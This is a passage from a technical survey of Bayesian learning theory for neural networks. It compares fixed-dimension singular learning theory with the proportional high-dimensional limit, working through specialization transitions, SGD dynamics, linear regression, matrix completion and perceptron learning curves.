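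They also sampled posteriors with HMC. Chains that started at the teacher's weights reached the predicted error of the specialized state over a range of sample sizes, activations and outgoing weights. This confirms that the state exists and has the predicted error. These runs are weaker evidence for the transition point, because a chain that starts at the teacher can stay there even when the specialized state is only metastable. The transition point depends on comparing the free energies of the states.

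Chains that started from random weights quickly reached the error of the universal phase. In networks whose outgoing weights take only a few values, the chains then stayed on a plateau for a time that grew exponentially with $d$, even where theory predicts that the specialized state has the lower free energy. An extension of message passing to wide networks also reaches the same error, and by construction it cannot find the specialized state. With Gaussian outgoing weights, Barbier and colleagues found no clear evidence that specialization is hard to reach, but they call their tests inconclusive.

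Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, showed similar plateaus. In a ReLU network it plateaued at twice the error of the universal phase. This is also the error of a single posterior draw, because the draw and the teacher deviate from the posterior average independently and by the same amount. Averaging $s$ draws reduces the factor from 2 to $(s+1)/s$. A student with 500 hidden units, learning from a teacher with 100, reached about the error of a five-draw average, as if Adam had stored five posterior draws side by side. The extra width lowered the plateau but did not produce specialization.

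The theory may not be exact for every activation. For purely quadratic units with Gaussian weights, a rigorous result rules out specialization, but the theory's equations predict it when the network has fewer hidden units than inputs. The free energies differ by at most about 1%, and Barbier and colleagues cannot tell whether the discrepancy comes from the theory or from numerical error. They conjecture that the theory is exact for networks with one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part.

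### Units and layers that specialize in turn

When the outgoing weights differ, the units with the largest weights specialize first, because they affect the labels most. There are two transitions if the weights take two sizes, and a long sequence of transitions if the weights are continuously distributed.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, analyse such sequences for activations without a quadratic part. Unit $i$ becomes learnable when

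$$\frac{n}{d}\,\frac{v_i^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold set by the activation, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\varepsilon$ the current best error. At this point its overlap jumps from zero to a finite value. Each jump lowers $\varepsilon$, which makes the remaining units slightly easier to learn.

If the $i$th largest outgoing weight is proportional to $1/i$, the number of learnable units grows as $\sqrt{n/d}$ and the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as much data doubles the number of learnable units and halves the error. A sequence of sharp transitions can therefore look like a smooth power law. Once every unit is learnable, the error falls as $1/n$. Nguyen and Barbier used Adam to train students on data from a 100-unit teacher. When data were limited, the students predicted better with fewer units than the teacher, because surplus units fitted noise.

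For two hidden layers of tanh units with Gaussian outgoing weights, Barbier and colleagues predict that the first layer specializes before the second, and HMC chains started at the teacher show the same order. The second layer cannot specialize until the first has begun to, but the student can partly learn the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either matrix. If the outgoing weights are all equal, the student learns the second layer and this product together in one abrupt transition. For three or more hidden layers, the theory covers only activations with neither a linear nor a quadratic part, and it predicts that all layers specialize at the same point.

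### Stochastic gradient descent with fresh data

The exponential delays occur when the training set has a fixed size of order $d^2$. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, study SGD that uses a new example at every step. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, while the overlaps between individual units remain tiny. They estimate that specialization begins after a number of steps of order

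$$\frac{k^r}{(\log k)^{r-2}},$$

where $r$ is the lowest degree above two that appears in the activation. For tanh units $r = 3$, and for ReLU units, which have no cubic part, $r = 4$.

This time grows as a power of the width rather than exponentially. Each step uses a new example, so SGD needs more data to specialize than the posterior does. For tanh units, SGD needs on the order of $d^3/\log d$ examples, compared with order $d^2$ for the posterior. Learning the linear and quadratic parts first also speeds up specialization by a constant factor, because it removes some of the gradient noise. The estimate assumes that all outgoing weights are equal and fixed, and that the learning rate goes to zero as the network grows.

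### Random inputs and matched teachers

Nearly all these results assume inputs made of independent random numbers and labels generated by a random teacher network with the same architecture as the student. The exact posterior also requires the student's prior, activation and noise level to match the teacher's. Real data meet none of these conditions exactly, and researchers have tested some of them separately.

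Barbier and colleagues replaced the random inputs with MNIST digits, shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels, but still took the labels from a random teacher with tanh units. The theory requires only the covariance of the images, and its predictions matched the simulations except when $n/d^2$ was small. They attribute that mismatch to a few directions in which the images vary far more than in the rest. The theory can thus describe some correlated inputs, but the experiment did not test whether the rule that assigns digit labels resembles a random network. The theory does not yet cover correlated inputs for activations with a quadratic part, such as ReLU.

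Some mismatches between student and teacher matter less. The theory could predict the plateau error of the student with 500 hidden units, and HMC chains that wrongly assumed Gaussian weights reached the same plateau when the teacher's weights were binary. Barbier and colleagues also argue that their ratio of data to weights is realistic, because making the best use of computing power when training language models means increasing data and parameters in equal proportion. The staircase of transitions also depends on the assumption that a few features matter much more than the rest. Nguyen and Barbier motivate this assumption with power laws in natural images and word frequencies, but acknowledge that these do not measure how important each feature is to a task.

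## Fixed dimension and the proportional limit compared

Watanabe's formulas describe a fixed model as the number of examples $n$ goes to infinity. The results for perceptrons and committee machines let $n$ and the number of weights $d$ go to infinity together, at a fixed ratio $\alpha = n/d$. Physicists take a similar limit for matter, which nLab's *thermodynamic limit* defines as letting the volume and the number of particles grow while their ratio approaches a constant.

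A real network has one $n$ and one $d$, so it isn't obvious which limit describes it. If the proportional limit approaches Watanabe's formula once $\alpha$ is large, the order in which $n$ and $d$ grow does not matter, and the two theories describe different ends of one learning curve. The proportional limit does approach the formula in some models, but in others it doesn't, even when $\alpha$ is very large.

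### Linear regression in both limits

Bayesian linear regression is solvable in both regimes. Let the output be $w\cdot x$ plus noise of variance 1. Each of the $d$ weights has a standard Gaussian prior, and the inputs are independent with variance $1/d$. The true weights are drawn from the prior.

Let $m$ be the posterior variance of one weight. Each example measures that weight through an input whose square is about $1/d$. The noise in this measurement has variance $1+m$, where 1 comes from the labels and $m$ from uncertainty about all the other weights. The $n$ examples therefore add $\alpha/(1+m)$ to the prior precision of 1, so

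$$m = \frac{1}{1+\alpha/(1+m)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m^2+\alpha m-1 = 0.$$

The prediction for a new input is a Gaussian with variance $1+m$, and the squared error of its mean is $m$ on average. The Bayes error, which is the prediction's expected KL divergence from the truth, is therefore $\frac12\log(1+m)$. The model is regular, with $\lambda = d/2$, so Watanabe's formula $\lambda/n$ gives $1/(2\alpha)$.

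| $\alpha$ | $m$ | Error in the proportional limit | $\lambda/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.334 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.241 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.0472 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.00497 | 0.005 |

For large $\alpha$ the error is $1/(2\alpha) - 1/(4\alpha^2)$ plus smaller terms, so the two limits agree. With little data they differ widely. With no examples, the predictive variance is 2 and the error is only $\frac12\log 2$, or 0.347. The formula $\lambda/n$ does not account for the prior, so it has no such upper bound.

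### A remainder that grows with the model

The free energy converges much more slowly than the error. Adding up the errors from the first example to the last gives the average penalty per weight,

$$\tfrac12\big[\alpha\log(1+m) + m - 1 - \log m\big],$$

which approaches $\frac12\log\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large. The whole penalty is therefore about $\frac d2\log(n/d)$, whereas the leading term of Watanabe's formula is $\frac d2\log n$. There is no contradiction, because the missing $-\frac d2\log d$ does not change as $n$ grows and so belongs to the bounded remainder, $O_p(1)$. But that remainder is bounded only for a fixed model.

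With 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples, the penalty is 1,178, but the leading term $\lambda\log n$ is 4,605. The error formula $\lambda/n$ is only 6% off, because the error is the increase in free energy from one more example, and a constant in the free energy cancels. For the leading term to come within 10% of the penalty, $n$ would have to be about $d^{11}$. The exact constant depends on the scale of the inputs and the prior. Comparing two solutions of a large network by $\lambda\log n$ alone can therefore select the wrong one, even when there are enough data for $\lambda/n$ to predict their errors well.

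### When a large ratio is not enough

Linear regression is an easy case because its posterior is exactly Gaussian. In other regular models, the classical theory relies on the posterior becoming Gaussian as data accumulate. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) bounds the distance between the posterior and its Gaussian approximation by a model-dependent factor times $\sqrt{d^2/n}$, which guarantees a good match when $n$ is much larger than $d^2$. Most earlier work needed $n$ to be much larger than $d^3$. An upper bound may overstate how strongly the error depends on $d$, so *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (2023) isolates the leading part of the error. These conditions concern the shape of the whole posterior, and the average prediction error may settle at smaller $n$.

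The inputs in the linear regression above varied equally in every direction, which is unusually convenient. Suppose instead that input $i$ has variance $1/i^2$. The data then determine weight $i$ only once $n$ exceeds about $i^2$, so they determine only about $\sqrt n$ weights. With 10,000 weights and 100,000 examples, $\alpha$ is still 10, but the error is 0.0024 and $\lambda/n$ is 0.05, about 20 times too large. At any fixed $\alpha$, this factor grows without limit as $d$ increases. $\lambda/n$ comes within 10% of the error only when $n$ reaches about $2.8\,d^2$, or 280 million examples here.

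### Matrix completion as a singular test

In a singular model, $\lambda$ has to be recalculated for every size and every true function. Matrix completion is a well-understood case. Each example is one noisy entry, chosen at random, of an $N\times N$ matrix, and the model writes that matrix as a product $UV$, where $U$ has $H$ columns and $V$ has $H$ rows. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* derives $\lambda$ for this model. If the true rank is $r$ and $H+r$ is even, the result for square matrices simplifies to

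$$\lambda = \frac{(H+r)N}{2} - \frac{(H+r)^2}{8}.$$

(If $H+r$ is odd, $\lambda$ is $1/8$ higher than this. The paper's formula subtracts the $1/8$ instead, which would give $1/4$ for the loss $a^2b^2$, whose learning coefficient is $1/2$.)

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $H = 100$, $\lambda$ is 48,750 if the true matrix is zero, about 72,200 if its rank is 50, and 95,000 if its rank is 100. A regular model with the same number of weights would have $\lambda = 100{,}000$. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out, for the closely related reduced-rank regression, that the coefficient depends on the rank that a statistician wants to find.

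The PAC-Bayes paper also derives a guarantee for finite $n$, on the grounds that Watanabe's arguments do not apply directly when $d$ is much larger than $n$. Its bound contains $\lambda\log n$ plus a remainder independent of $n$. For matrix completion, the paper shows only that the size-dependent part of the remainder is at most of order $H^2N$ times a logarithm. With $N = 1{,}000$, $H = 10$, a true rank of 2 and a million observations, $\lambda\log n$ is about 83,000, while $2H^2N\log(rN^2)$ is about 2.9 million. The true remainder may be far smaller, but the guarantee does not establish that $\lambda\log n$ dominates.

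We can calculate the whole learning curve when $H = 1$ and the true matrix is zero. We write the model as $uv^\top/\sqrt N$, with a standard Gaussian prior on every weight and noise of variance 1. A typical entry has size $1/\sqrt N$, so one observation carries little information, and $n$ must grow as $N^2$ to determine the $2N$ weights. We therefore hold $s = n/N^2$, the number of observations per entry, fixed.

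Integrating over $v$ and then over the direction of $u$ leaves a free energy that depends only on $p = |u|^2/N$. Divided by $N$, and for $s$ above 1, its excess over the free energy of the true matrix is

$$\frac{p-1}{2} + \frac12\log s + 1 - \frac{2sp}{1+sp}.$$

The last term arises because $u$ lines up with the strongest pattern in the noise. The minimum is at $p = (2\sqrt s-1)/s$, and differentiating the minimum with respect to $n$ gives the Bayes error on the next entry:

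$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt s}\right)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac N2.$$

Below $s = 1$ the error is zero to this order. Posterior draws of $u$ and $v$ still have lengths typical of the prior, but they point in unrelated directions, so their average prediction is almost exactly zero. The table gives the error as a share of $\lambda/n$ in both models.

| $\alpha$ or $s$ | Linear regression | Rank-one matrix |
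|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

So the limits agree in this singular model too, but the correction shrinks only as $2/\sqrt s$, compared with $1/(2\alpha)$ in linear regression. The proportional limit also has a sharp transition at $s = 1$, which $\lambda$ does not indicate.

The calculation is much harder when the rank grows with the size of the matrix. *Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (2021) treats this case with a version of the replica method in which the overlap between two copies is a large matrix. The order parameter is the distribution of that matrix's singular values, which the method assumes is the same for all pairs of copies.

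Deep linear networks offer another way to compare limits. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) gives the marginal likelihood in closed form for any depth, width, number of examples and input dimension, so one can choose the limit after solving the model. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) notes that this result covers networks with a single output. Depth also makes it less obvious which ratio to hold fixed. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) fixes depth times the number of examples, divided by width. As this ratio goes to zero, the network reduces to a kernel method.

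### A small network far from its limit

*Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* makes a stronger objection to the fixed-dimension theory, using a network with one input and 128 tanh units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} a_i\tanh(b_ix),$$

which learns from data whose true function is zero. The post first gave $\lambda = 64$. Watanabe wrote to the author that this was wrong, and a short calculation confirms that $\lambda$ is much smaller.

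The Taylor series of tanh contains only odd powers, and the coefficient of $x^k$ in $f$ is proportional to $\sum_i a_ib_i^k$. Consider parameters whose incoming weights $b_i$ are all below $n^{-t}$. With $H$ units they occupy a share of about $n^{-tH}$ of the prior. The coefficient of $x^k$ is then already as small as $n^{-kt}$, and to fit the data it has to be below about $n^{-1/2}$. If $kt$ is less than $1/2$, this costs a further factor of $n^{-(1/2-kt)}$. Adding the exponents gives

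$$\lambda \le \min_t\Big[Ht + \sum_{k\ \text{odd}}\max\big(0,\tfrac12-kt\big)\Big].$$

For 128 units the best choice is $t = 1/46$, and $\lambda$ is at most 5.65.

*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives a general bound for wide networks. With $M$ inputs, $J$ outputs and $H$ hidden units, it is

$$\lambda \le \frac M2\left(\frac{2JH^M}{(M-1)!}\right)^{1/(M+1)}.$$

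For the tanh network this gives 8. With $M$ fixed, the bound grows as $H^{M/(M+1)}$, more slowly than the number of weights.

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that $2\lambda$ is at least the rank of the loss's matrix of second derivatives at a minimum. The two are equal in linear regression, but in the tanh network that matrix is zero when all the weights are zero, so the bound gives only $2\lambda \ge 0$ there. The paper also bounds the number of functions needed to approximate, within a tolerance $\tau$, all the losses near a best parameter by $(1+C/(\tau-\rho))^{2\lambda}$. This bound does not contain $d$ explicitly, but the constants $C$ and $\rho$ can differ between models, so it does not settle what happens as $d$ grows.

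Even with the corrected $\lambda$, the formula still fails at realistic sample sizes, as the post's author maintained after accepting the correction. In the calculation above, the incoming weights shrink as $n^{-1/46}$. This factor is still 0.74 with a million examples, and reducing it to a tenth takes $10^{46}$. In the author's sampling experiment, the estimate of $\lambda$ rose roughly as the square of $\log n$ instead of settling at a constant, though the author warns that sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable.

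### Four types of learning curve

The noiseless perceptron follows a different law from regression. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) used the annealed approximation to classify how the error falls with $n$. In the table, $a$ and $c$ are constants that differ from row to row. A deterministic machine gives each input one label, and a stochastic machine gives each input a probability for every label.

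| Machine | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one correct parameter | noiseless | $a/n$ |
| Deterministic, correct parameters fill a positive volume | noiseless | $a/n^2$ |
| Deterministic | noisy | $a/\sqrt n$ |
| Stochastic | noisy | $c + a/n$ |

Counting volumes explains the noiseless rows. In a perceptron with continuous weights, the prior volume of students with error below $\varepsilon$ scales as $\varepsilon^d$, as in the earlier annealed calculation, and $Z$ is roughly this volume at $\varepsilon = 1/n$. The free energy then grows as $d\log n$, and each new example adds $d/n$ to it. If the correct parameters fill a volume $V_0$, $Z$ is instead about $V_0 + V_1/n$ for some constant $V_1$, and each new example adds only $V_1/(V_0n^2)$.

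Linear regression belongs in the last row, and its volume scales as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, as in any regular model. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, prove that any regular stochastic machine that contains the true distribution has an excess log loss of $d/(2n)$. For noiseless classifiers of any architecture, *A universal theorem on learning curves* gives $d/n$. With 100 examples per weight, the excess is 0.005 in regression and 0.01 in the perceptron.

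The factor of two arises as it does in equipartition. A coordinate whose energy is proportional to $|x|$ has an average energy of $T$, while one whose energy is proportional to $x^2$ has $T/2$. The perceptron resembles the first case because tilting its weights by a small angle changes its labels on a share of inputs proportional to the angle. Watanabe's upper bound of $d/2$ on the learning coefficient does not apply, because his theorem requires an analytic log-likelihood and a single wrong label gives the noiseless perceptron infinite energy.

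The replica equations for the perceptron also give a log loss of $1/\alpha = d/n$ when $\alpha$ is large, so here too the order of limits does not matter. The smaller constants found earlier are for the rate of wrong labels, not the log loss. The annealed approximation overstates those constants, so the classification of Amari and colleagues gives the right power of $n$ in this case but not a reliable constant.

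### The case for each limit

Watanabe avoids the thermodynamic limit because layered networks, unlike a single inner product of inputs and weights, are not homogeneous. He leaves open how to study large layered networks without that limit. He compares these networks to Bose–Einstein condensation, where he thinks the limit also fails. The comparison is awkward because the textbook account of condensation in a uniform ideal gas uses the thermodynamic limit.

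Some layered models, such as committee machines and wide networks, have a proportional limit. But their inputs are statistically alike, and their hidden units are interchangeable or differ only through a known distribution of outgoing weights. For a trained language model, it isn't clear how to define the same network at twice the size, or the data for it. Watanabe's theorem doesn't require these definitions, because it applies to a fixed network and data distribution.

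Physicists take the proportional limit because large networks rarely have many examples per weight. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) calls it the relevant limit for neural models with many synaptic weights and for high-dimensional data. Chen and colleagues measured the learning capacity of an AllCNN network with 262,238 weights and at most 50,000 training images, so $\alpha$ is 0.19. With $\lambda = d/2$, the formula $\lambda/n$ would predict an excess loss of 2.6 nats per image, more than the 2.3 nats lost by guessing at random among ten classes. A smaller $\lambda$ would give a more plausible prediction, but it would not make $n$ large enough for the theorem to apply.

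*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay critical of the fixed-dimension theory, adds that the theory needs exact singularities. A target matrix with many small singular values instead of exact zeros counts as full rank in the limit of infinite data. Singular values too small to detect from the data can be treated as zero, as Watanabe and Amari did for true distributions close to a singularity, if a wide gap separates the large values from the small ones. The essay's example is a trained weight matrix whose singular values fall as a power law, which leaves no gap. New directions then keep becoming detectable as the amount of data grows, and no single $\lambda$ describes the free energy. The essay reports that the singular prediction fails for such a matrix but omits the calculation. The theory fails in a similar way for linear regression with input variances of $1/i^2$.

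The proportional limit also has restrictions, but researchers have relaxed some of them for linear models. *Performance of Bayesian linear regression in a model with mismatch* (2021) derives equations for a learner whose assumptions are wrong. *Random linear estimation with rotationally-invariant designs* (2022) replaces independent inputs with a broader class of random matrices, at high temperature. *Information-theoretic limits and approximate message-passing for high-dimensional time series* (2025) treats time-series data, for a learner who knows the true prior and noise.

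| | Fixed model, $n\to\infty$ | $n$ and $d\to\infty$ together |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | any analytic model that meets the finite-variance condition | models that a manageable set of order parameters describes |
| Data | any distribution of independent examples | mostly random inputs, with labels from a known type of teacher |
| Learning curve | only its end, $\lambda/n$ | all of it, with constants |
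| Sharp transitions | when the prior or the true function changes | also when the amount of data changes |

The proportional limit can also miss a singularity entirely, because it keeps only terms proportional to $d$. Take a linear network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = a\,(b\cdot x)$, with $d$ inputs of variance $1/d$, standard Gaussian priors and a true function of zero. Setting $a = 0$ is enough to reproduce the truth, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$ for any $d$ above 1. Integrating over $b$ leaves an average energy for $a$ of about $\frac14a^4(n+n^2/d)$, and the free energy therefore grows as $\frac14\log(n+n^2/d)$. The Bayes error is

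$$\frac{1}{4n}\cdot\frac{1+2\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

which rises from half of $\lambda/n$ at small $\alpha$ to all of it at large $\alpha$. A calculation that keeps only the free energy per weight would report an error of zero at every $\alpha$.
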